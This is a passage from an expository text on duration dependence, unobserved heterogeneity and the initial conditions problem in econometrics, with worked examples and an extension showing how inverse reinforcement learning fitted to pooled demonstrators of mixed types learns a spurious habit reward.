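Both terms refer to the people still present at time t. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2023), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, proved this for any mixture of types whose exit rates change smoothly. They note that it is related to Fisher's 1930 theorem in evolutionary biology, that the rate at which a population's fitness increases equals its genetic variance in fitness. Among the unemployed, the workers who "survive" are those with low exit rates, so the average exit rate falls.

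In the example, the exit rates are 0.2 above and 0.2 below their average of 0.3, so their variance is 0.04. Because the example uses monthly steps rather than continuous time, we divide the variance by the share who remain, 0.70. The average exit rate therefore falls by 0.057, from 0.300 to 0.243.

If every individual's exit rate is constant over time, the first term of the identity is zero, but the population's rate still falls as long as the people who remain have different rates.

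The variance can also outweigh a rise in everyone's rate. Suppose each person's monthly chance of finding work goes up by 0.03 every month, so that the fast leavers go from 0.50 to 0.53 to 0.56 and the slow leavers from 0.10 to 0.13 to 0.16. The population's exit rate still falls over the first four months, from 0.300 to 0.273 to 0.252 to 0.244. It rises to 0.249 in the fifth month, when few fast leavers remain. An analyst with only the first four months of data would conclude that unemployment reduces people's chances of finding work, although everyone's chances are rising.

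Heckman states as a general proposition that uncontrolled unobserved differences bias estimated exit rates towards negative duration dependence. Sorting can only lower the average, so a rising population rate is good evidence that at least some individuals' rates are rising. A falling population rate is compatible with individual rates that fall, stay constant or rise.

### Patterns that sorting alone cannot produce

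A mixture of constant rates cannot imitate every falling exit rate, and Heckman calls the belief that it can a common mistake. If each person's rate is constant, the number of people leaving must fall from month to month, each drop must be smaller than the last, the differences between the drops must also shrink, and so on indefinitely. In the table, the numbers who find work are 600, 340, 206 and 135, so the drops are 260, 134 and 71.

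Now suppose that 1,000 identical workers each have a 0.3 chance of finding a job in each of the first two months and a 0.1 chance in each later month, because employers throw out applications from anyone unemployed for longer. In the first four months, 300, 210, 49 and 44 of them find work. The number falls by 90 from the first month to the second, then by 161 from the second to the third. No mixture of constant rates could produce a larger drop after a smaller one, so an analyst with enough data could rule out sorting as the whole explanation.

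The test would not detect a smoother decline in individual exit rates. In Heckman's example, each person's exit rate falls as a power of elapsed time, but the survivor function still satisfies all the conditions, so some mixture of people with constant rates would produce exactly the same function. Passing the test therefore does not show that individual rates are constant.

### What Heckman and Singer added in 1984

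Researchers understood the sorting effect well before 1984. In reliability engineering, Proschan showed in 1963 that a mixture of items with constant failure rates has a falling failure rate. Statisticians in the field later warned against the common practice of pooling test data on different parts to get a larger sample, because the pooled failure rate may fall even if every part becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

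Lancaster introduced the problem to the study of unemployment in 1979. He assumed that the unobserved differences between workers followed a gamma distribution, a smooth curve over positive numbers, and estimated its variance along with the effect of elapsed time. In 1980, Lancaster and Nickell cautioned that a wrong assumption about these differences could distort the estimated duration dependence. For proportional models, in which everyone's exit rate follows the same path over time up to a personal multiple, Lancaster's 1992 textbook separated the effects of elapsed time and of differences between people on the population's exit rate. Alvarez and colleagues extended this result to any mixture of individual exit rates.

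Heckman and Singer (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, showed with both theory and data that estimates correcting for unobserved differences between people are very sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumes for those differences. An analyst can therefore allow for these differences and still get the duration dependence wrong.

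A continuous-time version of the two-group example shows how this happens. The true rates are again constant, at 0.5 and 0.1 a month. An analyst assumes that the rates follow a gamma distribution, with the correct mean (0.3) and variance (0.04), and that any change over time multiplies everyone's rate by the same factor.

| Month | Actual population exit rate | Rate the gamma model predicts if individual rates are constant | Exit rate she infers for a person of average type |
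|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.145 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.52 |

A gamma distribution with this mean and variance includes some people whose rates are close to zero. As others leave, these people come to make up most of those who remain, so the model predicts that the population's rate will keep falling. The actual rate levels off at 0.1. To reconcile the two, the analyst must conclude that individual rates fall for about eight months and then rise steeply, although nobody's rate changed.

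If the gamma distribution were correct, an analyst who assumed two types would make the opposite mistake. Her model would predict that the exit rate levels off, so when the rate kept falling, she would attribute the later decline to a loss of skills or motivation.

Heckman and Singer represented the unobserved differences by a few points instead of a chosen curve. Each point is a type with its own exit rate and share of the population, and their estimator finds the exit rates and shares that make the observed spells most likely. In the example, two points at 0.5 and 0.1 would be enough. They proved that the estimator converges to the true distribution as the sample grows. When they applied it to a sample of unemployed workers, its estimates agreed with standard search theory, while those from conventional methods did not.

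The method still requires an analyst to specify how an individual's exit rate may vary over time, and a mistake about that variation can distort the estimated types. *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* reports that computing difficulties have often led researchers to be flexible about either the variation over time or the types, but not both. Heckman and Taber explain in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis* that variation in recorded characteristics can also help to separate types from the effect of time.

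Estimates also depend on how the analyst treats recorded circumstances that change during a spell. In a comparison included in Heckman's lectures, Flinn and Heckman fitted the same model of people leaving employment three times, with the national unemployment rate and marital status among the explanatory variables.

| Treatment of changing variables | Coefficient on the logarithm of time in the job | Fall in the exit rate when time in the job doubles | Coefficient on the national unemployment rate |
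|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the spell | −0.137 | 9% | −1.800 |
| Value at the start of the spell | −0.230 | 15% | 0.569 |
| Allowed to vary during the spell | −0.341 | 21% | 0.209 |

The estimated duration dependence more than doubles between the top row and the bottom, and the coefficient on unemployment changes sign. Averaging distorts the estimates because a variable with a trend has a different average in a long spell than in a short one, so the average partly reflects how long the spell lasted.

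### Joblessness in Austria

Alvarez and colleagues used the identity to split an observed decline into its two parts. They analyzed Austrian social security records for 1986 to 2007, which cover all private-sector workers. They studied people aged 25 to 59 and counted time between jobs as non-employment if the worker registered as unemployed for at least one day of it. They excluded maternity leave and retirement.

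They studied workers who had lost jobs more than once. If all workers were alike, the length of a worker's first spell without a job would not help predict the length of the second. Among the 783,810 workers who completed both spells within two years, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.24.

In their model, each worker has a net benefit from working, which drifts up or down and also fluctuates at random. She takes a job when this benefit reaches a threshold. Her exit rate therefore starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then declines. The height and timing of the peak depend on two numbers that can differ freely from worker to worker. They represented these differences with a limited number of types, as Heckman and Singer had done, and found 22 types, ten of which made up 99 per cent of the workers.

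The researchers first assumed that every worker's benefit drifted towards taking a job. Under that assumption, 99 per cent of first spells would end within two years, but the true share was between 76 and 89 per cent. They therefore allowed the benefit to drift away from work, in which case a worker may never return, and found this drift in 31 to 36 per cent of workers.

To separate sorting from individual change, the researchers divided both sides of the identity by H, which turns each term into a proportional change. Adding up the individual changes from the start of the spell gives the exit rate that would have resulted without sorting. The table gives ranges because several distributions of types fit the data equally well.

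| | Observed weekly exit rate (model estimate) | Weekly exit rate without sorting |
|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 4.5–5.0% (about week 10) | 7.0–7.7% (about week 19) |
| After one year | 0.8–1.0% | 3.9–4.6% |
| After two years | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–1.7% |

Between weeks 10 and 19 the population's exit rate fell while the typical individual's was still rising, so sorting accounts for all of the decline in those weeks. After half a year, sorting had reduced the population's rate to about 35 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, and after two years to 8 or 9 per cent.

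Much of the later decline remains after removing the effect of sorting. Without sorting, the rate at two years was less than a quarter of its peak. At the midpoints of the ranges, this rate fell by a factor of about 2.7 during the second year, and sorting lowered the population's rate by a further factor of about 2.5. In these data, long joblessness therefore seems to reduce a person's chances of leaving unemployment, but an analyst who ignored differences between types would greatly exaggerate the effect.

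These results depend less on the proportional form than most earlier work did. In *The Proportional Hazard Model* (2015), a preliminary draft, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer had already acknowledged that this form might be too restrictive. It assumes that a worker who is more likely than another to leave at one stage is more likely to leave at every stage, which implies that people with shorter first spells have higher exit rates throughout their second spells. In the Austrian records, however, workers whose first spell had lasted 10 to 14 weeks found jobs faster during weeks 10 to 25 of the second spell than workers whose first spell had lasted less than five weeks.

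The contradiction makes sense if some workers have a regular rhythm, as in seasonal trades. One of the three most common types in the estimates had a very high exit rate in the early weeks but the lowest of the three after week 23. A worker can therefore have a relatively high exit rate early in a spell and a relatively low one later. The variance identity allows for this because it compares rates only at a given moment.

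### The case for a real decline

Several researchers have concluded that sorting matters little. Krueger, Cramer and Cho (2014) found that recorded differences between workers explained little of the fall in the exit rate, and inferred that unrecorded differences were also unimportant. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016), using German data, and DellaVigna and colleagues (2017) reached similar conclusions. If they are right, most of the fall is a real effect of being out of work.

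Alvarez and colleagues confirmed the finding about recorded differences. For example, the changing mix of men and women contributed almost nothing to the decline, because both left non-employment in similar patterns. Differences in workers' predicted chances of being rehired by their old employers also contributed almost nothing. Within each of these groups, however, they found strong sorting on unrecorded characteristics.

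Recorded differences are therefore weak evidence about unrecorded ones. In the two-group example, suppose that half of the fast leavers and half of the slow leavers are women. Women then make up 50 per cent of the unemployed in every month, so an analyst would find no sorting by sex, even though the share of fast leavers falls from 50 to 15 per cent.

A weakness of the Austrian estimates is the assumption that a worker's type is the same in both of her spells. Heckman's lectures describe lagged duration dependence, in which the length of an earlier spell affects the exit rate in a later one. If a worker permanently lost skills during a long first spell, her second spell would tend to be long as well, and the model would classify her as a type that had always been slow to find work. Part of the correlation of 0.24 could come from such damage. In that case the estimates would attribute to sorting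 some of the harm that unemployment does, just as controlling for fixed tastes can remove the effect of habits formed long ago.

The sample also over-represents workers with unstable careers. To estimate the types, the researchers needed records covering more than four years from the start of a worker's first spell, excluding time in the job that followed it. Of the 1.54 million workers whose records were long enough before that time was subtracted, between 0.96 and 1.12 million qualified. Most of those left out had returned to work within two years and never lost their jobs again. The result may not apply to people who are unemployed only once in an otherwise steady career.

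### Prices that stay put

A price spell is the time a shop keeps a product at the same price, and its exit rate is the chance that the price changes this week. The longer a price has lasted, the less likely it is to change. Differences between products could explain this, whereas nobody here can lose skills by waiting. If a shop changes the price of lettuce every fortnight and the price of light bulbs once a year, the oldest prices in the shop will mostly be on light bulbs.

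Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2021), in *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*, examined weekly store data with a proportional model that let the unobserved differences take any form. These differences accounted for a large part of the fall in the exit rate, but the rate for an individual price still declined. The proportional form fit regular price changes better than temporary ones, such as sales.

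In a 2021 version of their paper, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer reported that a model in which all firms were alike could accurately predict how the economy responds to a change in monetary policy. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, they instead concluded that unobserved differences between firms had an economically meaningful effect on how output responds, in a model where the timing of price changes depends on how long a price has lasted.

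## How people of different types come to occupy different states

Heterogeneity means only that types differ, while sorting is the process that gives different states different mixes of types. Suppose a shop reprices lettuce every fortnight and light bulbs once a year. This difference distorts the exit rate only because old prices cover a different mix of products from new ones. Now suppose the drivers in a town disagree strongly about motorways, but rain falls on all of them alike. Comparing wet mornings with dry ones still gives the average effect of rain on their chance of taking each route, because the same mix of drivers is on the road in both.

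### Type composition and the pooled policy

The pooled policy is the frequency of each action in each state across everyone in the panel. Any method that fits one reward to the panel has to account for these frequencies.

Suppose the records cover N people for T days each. A fraction μ_k of the people belong to type k, and they spend on average a fraction d_k(s) of their days in state s. Type k therefore contributes N·T·μ_k·d_k(s) records to that state, and in a fraction π_k(a | s) of them the person takes action a. Dividing the records in s that show action a by all the records in s cancels N and T:

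$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid s)=\sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s),\qquad w_k(s)=\frac{\mu_k\,d_k(s)}{\sum_j \mu_j\,d_j(s)}$$

The weights w_k(s) are the type composition of state s, and they depend on how many people belong to each type and how often those people visit the state. If one driver in ten loves narrow lanes, and these drivers spend 90 per cent of their days in a state where the others spend 10 per cent, they supply half the records there.

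### A village on the back road

Let A be the choice to take the back road. In state G the driver lives in the town, and in state H the driver lives in a village where tractors often block the back road in the morning. Type 1 drivers like back roads and type 2 drivers do not, but the tractors deter both types equally.

| | Town (G) | Village (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, type 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of A, type 2 | 30% | 20% |
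| Share who are type 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of A, everyone | 42.5% | 57.5% |

Each driver is 10 percentage points less likely to take the back road from the village than from the town, yet the pooled rate is 15 points higher in the village. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the council rehoused a random group of townspeople in the village and relied on the pooled rates, it would expect 57.5 per cent of them to take the back road, but only 32.5 per cent would.

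The gap between the two pooled rates splits exactly into two parts:

$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid H)-\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid G)=\underbrace{\sum_k \bar w_k\,[\pi_k(a\mid H)-\pi_k(a\mid G)]}_{\text{within types}}+\underbrace{\sum_k [w_k(H)-w_k(G)]\,\bar\pi_k(a)}_{\text{composition}}$$

Here w̄_k is the average of type k's shares in the two states, and π̄_k(a) is the average of its chances of choosing a. In the example, the within-type part is −10 points. The composition part is 0.5 × 0.75 for type 1 minus 0.5 × 0.25 for type 2, or +25 points.

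Averaging over the two states is a convention, and the "effect of the village" can depend on which mix of types we use. If the village made type 1 drivers 20 points less likely to choose A and did not affect type 2 drivers, the within-type part would be −5 points with the town's mix of types, −15 with the village's and −10 with the average.

If every state has the same mix of types, each bracket in the composition part is zero, however much the types differ. With both types in equal numbers in town and village, the pooled rates would be 55 and 45 per cent, and the gap would be the true −10 points. When there are only two types, the composition part reduces to a product:

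$$[w_1(H)-w_1(G)]\times[\bar\pi_1(a)-\bar\pi_2(a)]$$

The first factor measures sorting and the second measures the difference in tastes, so a false state effect appears only when both are nonzero. In the earlier population, whose two groups chose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is the entire apparent effect of habit.

Pooling can shrink a logit coefficient even without sorting. Moving from town to village lowers the log odds of A by 0.54 for either type, but with equal numbers of both types in each place, the pooled log odds fall by only 0.40. Without sorting, though, pooling cannot create an effect where none exists, because if neither type's policy changes between the states, the pooled rates don't change either.

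### How the mix comes to differ

The simplest cause is that the state records past choices, as in the population with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Recording more of the past separates the types more sharply. The group with probability 0.8 makes up 80 per cent of those who have just chosen A once, 94 per cent of those who have chosen it twice running and 98 per cent of those who have chosen it three times running, so the chance of choosing A again rises from 68 to 76 to 79 per cent. An analyst who included the length of the run in the state would see a habit that strengthens with repetition, as with the reinforced urns, even though nobody in this population has a habit.

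People of different types may also drop out of the records at different rates, just as some people leave unemployment faster than others. Suppose that each year 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second stop answering the survey. After three years the first group makes up 77 per cent of respondents, and the share choosing A has risen from 50 to 66 per cent. If the state includes age or years in the district, the analyst may attribute the rise to one of those instead of to the change in who responds.

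Researchers can keep the mix of types in a sample constant from year to year by including only people who appear in every year. Gørgens and Hyslop (2019) did this in *The Specification of Dynamic Discrete-Time Two-State Panel Data Models*, using American records of who was poor in each of 20 years, which left 5,248 people. The mix may still differ from that of the population, since people who answer a survey for 20 years may be unusually settled.

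Sorting can also happen at entry. Heckman describes theories of the labour market in which chance assigns workers to one of several markets, and working there then brings rewards for staying and shapes their preferences. If assignment is random, every market starts with the same mix of types, and later differences between workers in different markets are true state dependence. If workers instead choose the market that suits them, the mix differs from the first day.

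Choices of this kind affect many recorded circumstances besides past behaviour. Arulampalam and Stewart (2008), in *Simplified Implementation of the Heckman Estimator of the Dynamic Probit Model*, studied unemployment among British men interviewed each year from 1991 to 1996. In a model that assumed a man's lasting tendency towards unemployment was unrelated to his marital status and health, married men were less likely to be unemployed and men in poor health were more likely to be. Once the model allowed for a relationship, the coefficient on marriage fell by about two-thirds and the coefficient on poor health by about half. Neither differed significantly from zero. Much of the apparent protection from marriage may therefore have come from lasting differences between married and unmarried men. The standard errors also grew, so the data don't rule out a modest real effect.

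### Planning ahead

People who look ahead sort themselves more strongly, because they count the years they expect to spend in a state. Suppose each driver decides once, for good, whether to move to the village. Moving lowers this year's reward by 2.1 units, but from next year on it raises reward by 0.8 a year for type 1 drivers and 0.25 a year for type 2 drivers. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, these permanent gains are worth four times their yearly amount. The net gain from moving is then 3.2 − 2.1 = 1.1 for type 1 and 1.0 − 2.1 = −1.1 for type 2. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, 75 per cent of type 1 drivers and 25 per cent of type 2 drivers move, which gives the mix in the table.

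If the discount factor were zero, both types would consider only the cost of moving, and 11 per cent of each would move. Town and village would then have the same mix of types, and the pooled gap would equal the true effect of −10 points. The size of the bias in a pooled estimate can therefore depend on how patient people are, even when their tastes stay the same.

In Heckman's model of married women's work, a woman works in a given year if the best lifetime utility she can expect after working exceeds the best she can expect after not working. This calculation includes her expectations about children and divorce. Heckman pointed out that the unmeasured influences on her choices would be correlated over time even if the only random events in her life were momentary and unrelated from year to year. This is because her decisions this year and next year both depend on some of the same unmeasured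 expectations about her future.

The analyst can treat Ana's type, like the taste shocks, as a part of her state that only she sees, except that her type never changes. Ana uses it to forecast her future, but the analyst has to infer it from the states she reaches.

### The first recorded state

Records usually begin after people have been making choices for some time. The first entry for Ana might be a morning in March when she took the back road, but by then she has been choosing routes for years. Her first recorded state is therefore already a result of her type and her earlier choices. This is the initial conditions problem, which also affects records of grocery purchases.

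In Gørgens and Hyslop's data, spells of being poor or not poor that were already under way in the first year lasted 7.11 years on average, while spells that began later lasted 3.84. This is partly because later spells have less time to run before the records end. But long spells are also more likely to be in progress on any given date, and people who seldom change state are over-represented among them. Over the 20 years, 404 people never changed state, so they contributed only a first spell. A version of the model that treated first spells separately throughout fitted the data far better than one that treated them like other spells after a time.

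Allowing for types does not by itself solve the problem. Starting from the first recorded state s₀, the simplest likelihood for one person's later choices is

$$\sum_k \mu_k\prod_{t}\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This averages over types using the population shares μ_k, as though every starting state had the same mix of types. Suppose the records hold only two choices per person, again from the groups that choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Of the people who chose A first, 68 per cent choose it again, while 32 per cent of the others choose A second. The model treats both sets as an even mix of the two groups, so it attributes the whole gap to the first choice. Longer records reduce the error, because each person's later choices provide evidence of their type.

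Arulampalam and Stewart measured the bias in simulated data on 200 people, in which the previous choice had a true effect of 0.5. The process ran for 25 periods before the records began, and the records covered the first state and three later choices. A model that allowed for types but treated the first state as unrelated to them gave an average estimate of 1.37. Its test rejected the true value in 98 per cent of the samples, whereas a sound test would reject it in 5 per cent.

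### Heckman's and Wooldridge's remedies

An exact correction needs each person's full history, including past circumstances such as income and family size. The survey of married women lacked this information, so Heckman approximated the correction. He predicted each woman's earlier work experience from her schooling, region, parents' education and similar facts, and added the prediction as an explanatory variable. He noted that this method is exact only for testing whether state dependence is zero. His estimates of the size of state dependence, such as 0.136 for the older women, are therefore approximate, although he reported that the method performed reasonably well in simulations.

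The remedy that now carries Heckman's name adds an equation for the first recorded state. Wooldridge's, published in 2005, models the mix of types given that state. Written for a few discrete types, the two likelihoods are

$$\text{Heckman:}\quad \sum_k \mu_k\,p_k(s_0)\prod_t\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\qquad \text{Wooldridge:}\quad \sum_k w_k(s_0)\prod_t\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where p_k(s₀) is the chance that a person of type k is in state s₀ when the records begin. By the weighting formula, w_k(s₀) is μ_k p_k(s₀) divided by its sum over all types. The two expressions therefore differ only by the overall chance of starting in s₀. Heckman's version estimates how each type came to be there, and Wooldridge's goes straight to the resulting composition.

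In applied work, type is usually a continuous quantity α_i, such as a man's lasting tendency towards unemployment. Heckman's method assumes that α_i follows a normal distribution. The equation for the first year is a probit with its own coefficients, which includes θα_i, and θ measures how strongly type influenced the first state. Facts from before the records, such as family background, help to predict that state. Wooldridge's method assumes instead that

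$$\alpha_i=c_0+c_1\,y_{i0}+c'x_i+a_i$$

where y_i0 is the first recorded outcome, x_i contains the person's recorded circumstances in every later period, and a_i is normally distributed and unrelated to y_i0. Substituting this into the model turns the first outcome into one more explanatory variable, so ordinary software can estimate it.

Heckman's and Wooldridge's assumptions cannot both hold exactly unless the first state is unrelated to type. Under Wooldridge's assumptions, tendencies are normally distributed among the men who start unemployed and among the men who start employed, but around different averages. The two groups combined therefore do not have the single normal distribution that Heckman's method requires. In practice the difference may be small. The table gives Arulampalam and Stewart's estimates for the British men, all on the same scale.

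| Treatment of type and the first year | Effect of being unemployed a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Types ignored | about 1.8 |
| Types allowed for, first year unrelated to them | 1.35 |
| Heckman's method | 0.79 |
| Wooldridge's method | 0.85 |

Correcting for the first year reduced the estimated effect of past unemployment by more than allowing for types had done, but a sizeable effect remains under both methods. The estimate of θ was 0.88; a value of zero would mean that the first state was unrelated to type. The sample included only men who were working or looking for work at all six interviews, so the result may not hold for men who stopped looking for a time.

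In the simulated data, Heckman's method missed the true value by about 12 per cent on average and Wooldridge's by about 4 per cent, compared with 174 per cent when the first state was treated as unrelated to type. With four or more choices after the first, the error was about 3 per cent or less. With only two, the tests rejected the true value 14 to 18 per cent of the time. Neither method was consistently better. All the simulated populations had normally distributed types, so the simulations cannot show how accurate either method is for a population of two sharply different groups. Heckman and Singer's work on unemployment spells gives reason to worry about that case.

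Many researchers simplify Wooldridge's correction by replacing the full list of a person's circumstances with their averages over time. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2013), in *Avoiding biased versions of Wooldridge’s simple solution to the initial conditions problem*, showed that this can cause severe bias. A likely reason is that an average treats all years alike, although circumstances in the first year helped to bring about the first state and those in later years did not.

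A third approach assumes that the process has settled into a stable pattern, as Simonov and colleagues did for groceries. The chance p_k(s₀) is then the long-run share of time that type k spends in s₀, which the analyst can calculate from that type's policy. Arulampalam and Stewart consider the assumption hard to justify in most applications. Unemployment, for instance, rises and falls with the economy, and young workers have had little time to settle into any pattern.

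The usual forms of both Heckman's and Wooldridge's methods also assume that type has the same influence in every year. If the unmeasured influences drift, as Heckman found among married women, the first state is good evidence about the next year's choice but weaker evidence about much later choices. Both methods can let type's influence vary from year to year, but most applications of Heckman's have held it constant.

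## What one reward learned from mixed demonstrators reports

An econometrician who ignores types overestimates the state dependence coefficient. An IRL method applied to the same records produces a reward function, which someone may then program a machine to pursue. A short derivation shows how sorting affects that reward. No published experiment seems to have tested this conclusion directly, so it rests on the derivation and on econometric evidence from models with the same formulas.

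### From pooled choices to a reward

The basic IRL methods use nothing about the demonstrators except the pooled policy and the number of records in each state. To see this, take the logarithm of the likelihood and group the records by state:

$$\sum_i\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})=\sum_s N(s)\sum_a\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

N(s) is the number of records in state s across all people and days. The right-hand side no longer contains the index i, so shuffling the names on the records would not change the reward the method returns.

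Other common versions of IRL also ignore which demonstrator produced which data. One matches average feature counts, which Rawat and Rust show gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood. Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrators' state-action pairs from those of a simulated agent, and reward the agent for pairs that the classifier attributes to the demonstrators. The best possible classifier depends only on how often each pair occurs in the two sets.

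If the reward can take any value for each combination of state and action, then for any policy that gives no action probability zero, some reward reproduces it exactly. Rawat and Rust give the trivial case r(s, a) = log π(a | s), with σ = 1. With this reward, V is zero in every state. If V is zero, Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s), so the exponentials of Q are the choice probabilities. These sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, which is consistent with V being zero. The softmax rule then gives back π for every discount factor and every transition rule.

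It also works whoever produced the policy. For a pooled policy, the formula gives

$$r_{\text{pool}}(s,a)=\log\sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

where w_k(s) is type k's share of the records in state s. Suppose every individual behaves identically in two states, but the states attract different mixes of types. The learned reward for the same action then differs between the two states, although nobody's own reward does. The fit is perfect, so the analyst sees no misfit to investigate.

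A simulation would not alert her either. She might train an agent on the learned reward and compare how often the agent and the demonstrators visit each state and take each action there. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that these frequencies can match even when the demonstrators' behaviour depends on more than the current state. Their theorem covers a population of types, because we can treat each trajectory as beginning with a random draw of one type's policy. We get the matching policy by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to the state, which is also how we calculate the pooled policy.

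The frequencies match because people reach a state either at the start of the records or from an earlier state and action. If everyone faces the same transition probabilities, the number of arrivals depends on how often each state-action pair occurs, not on which people are involved. An agent with the same starting states as the group, and the same share of each action in each state, therefore reaches every state as often as the group does. The frequencies would generally differ if types faced different transition probabilities, for example if one type's cars broke down more often.

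Whole sequences can still differ. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it always repeats the action three times, the matching policy repeats it with probability 3/4 at each step. Both take four actions on average, but the matching policy sometimes stops at once and sometimes continues much longer.

### Couriers on two banks of a river

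A bicycle courier chooses each day whether to work on the left bank (L) or the right bank (R), and leaves his bicycle there overnight. The state is the bank where he worked yesterday, which is also where his bicycle is in the morning. Half the couriers choose L with probability 0.8 every day, and the other half choose it with probability 0.2. None of them cares where he worked yesterday or where his bicycle is.

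For the first type, working on the left bank is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than working on the right, and for the second type it is worth 1.39 less. These figures hold at any discount factor, because today's choice does not affect tomorrow's rewards.

The analyst fits a single reward to all the couriers. It pays a bonus b to a courier who stays on the bank where he worked yesterday and nothing to one who crosses. The pooled policy is the one worked out earlier for groups with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so 68 per cent of the couriers on either bank stay there. Because the two banks are mirror images in this model, V(L) equals V(R), and the future drops out of the comparison between staying and crossing. The estimate is therefore

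$$b=\log\frac{0.68}{0.32}=0.754$$

whatever the discount factor. The log-policy reward contains the same bonus. It gives −0.386 for staying and −1.139 for crossing, which differ by 0.754.

The result also holds when the two types are not equally common. If 70 per cent of the couriers belong to the first type, 74 per cent of those who worked on the left bank yesterday choose it again, and 42 per cent of the others choose it. To fit these data, the analyst needs a separate reward for the left bank as well as a bonus of 0.687 for staying. The discount factor still does not affect the bonus, because the value of tomorrow depends on where a courier works today and so shifts the comparison between the two banks by the same amount whichever bank the courier worked on yesterday.

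If the firm moved every bicycle to the left bank one night, the learned reward would repeat the pooled logit's mistake and predict 68 per cent there the next day instead of 50. The model would predict 56 and 52 per cent for the following two days, so the error from a single move would soon fade.

Checking the predictions on new records would not expose the error, as long as the couriers still chose their own banks. If the analyst scores each model by the average of −log(probability assigned to the choice made), where lower is better, a model that ignores yesterday's location scores 0.693. Adding the false bonus improves the score to 0.627, and the improvement carries over to couriers outside the original data. A model given each courier's type would score 0.500.

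Longer records of individual couriers show that the learned reward is false. Over 100 days, an agent trained on it would usually spend between 35 and 65 days on the left bank. Almost no real courier would, because couriers of the first type spend about 80 days there and those of the second type about 20.

### A reward for leaving that seems to fall

We can convert the exit rates of the 2,000 job seekers into a reward in the same way. We treat finding work as a choice, and set both the reward for a month of unemployment and the value of everything after finding work to zero. The only unknown is then the reward for leaving unemployment in a given month. With a discount factor of zero, this reward equals the log odds of leaving that month.

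| Month | Pooled exit rate | Learned reward for leaving, β = 0 | Learned reward for leaving, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.85 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.243 | −1.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.194 | −1.42 | −0.35 |

At β = 0, the true reward for leaving stays at 0 for the fast leavers and at −2.20 for the slow ones. The learned values lie between the two and match neither group. An employment office that relied on them would wrongly conclude that a job becomes less attractive to a person the longer she waits.

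The last column assumes that exit rates keep falling as they would with the same two groups. The reward for leaving falls more steeply there than at β = 0. A forward-looking person who stays unemployed can still leave later, but that option is worth less if the reward for leaving is going to fall. This should make waiting less appealing, so to explain the falling exit rates, the model must make the reward fall faster.

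### What every normalisation agrees on

An IRL method cannot recover a unique reward even from a single person's behaviour, so it might seem pointless to call one of its answers false. Rawat and Rust describe the rewards that fit the same choices equally well. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

produces the same policy as r. The added terms pay the person h for arriving in a state and charge h for being there the next day. Over a long sequence of states, all the payments and charges cancel except the charge for the starting state, which no later choice can change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* states the converse, that every reward with the same policy has this form.

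A normalisation is an extra assumption that selects one reward from this set. Economists often use an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, economists want an exact reward for simulating new policies, whereas IRL researchers often accept any reward in the set.

Some comparisons are the same under every normalisation. One is the difference in total value between two actions in the same state, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), which equals the log odds of choosing a over a′. When β is zero, the difference in immediate reward also equals these log odds. *Efficient Inference* proves that the difference in total expected reward between two policies is also the same under every normalisation, provided both policies start from the same states and face the recorded transitions.

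Other comparisons depend on the normalisation. For instance, if an action's reward is higher in one state than in another, the difference may come entirely from h.

One more comparison in the courier problem does not depend on h. It is the reward for L minus the reward for R when the bicycle is on the left bank, minus the same difference when it is on the right bank, and all the terms in h cancel. The table shows the result at β = 0.9 for the bonus model and for a model that uses "work on the right bank" as an anchor action with a reward of zero.

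| | L minus R, bicycle on left bank | L minus R, bicycle on right bank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for staying | 0.754 | −0.754 | 1.51 |
| Right bank fixed at zero | 0.075 | −1.432 | 1.51 |
| True reward, first type | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| True reward, second type | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |

The gap of 1.51 equals the pooled logit coefficient for the two groups. No normalisation can remove it, so the false habit is a separate problem from the non-uniqueness of rewards.

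Both problems can affect the same forecast. Suppose the firm starts collecting all the bicycles every night and leaving them on the right bank, so that today's choice no longer affects tomorrow's state. The bonus model predicts that 32 per cent of the couriers will work on the left bank each day, and the anchored model predicts 19 per cent, although the two models fit the original records equally well. The forecasts differ because the models use different normalisations. Both forecasts are below the true figure of 50 per cent because both models wrongly assume that couriers care where the bicycle is.

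Rawat and Rust warn that an anchor assumption can do serious harm, because rewards that are equivalent under one set of transitions stop being equivalent when the transitions change. They describe a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic and then fails on country roads, because the analysts did not separate drivers' preferences from the way city traffic behaves.

### When the false bonus cannot appear

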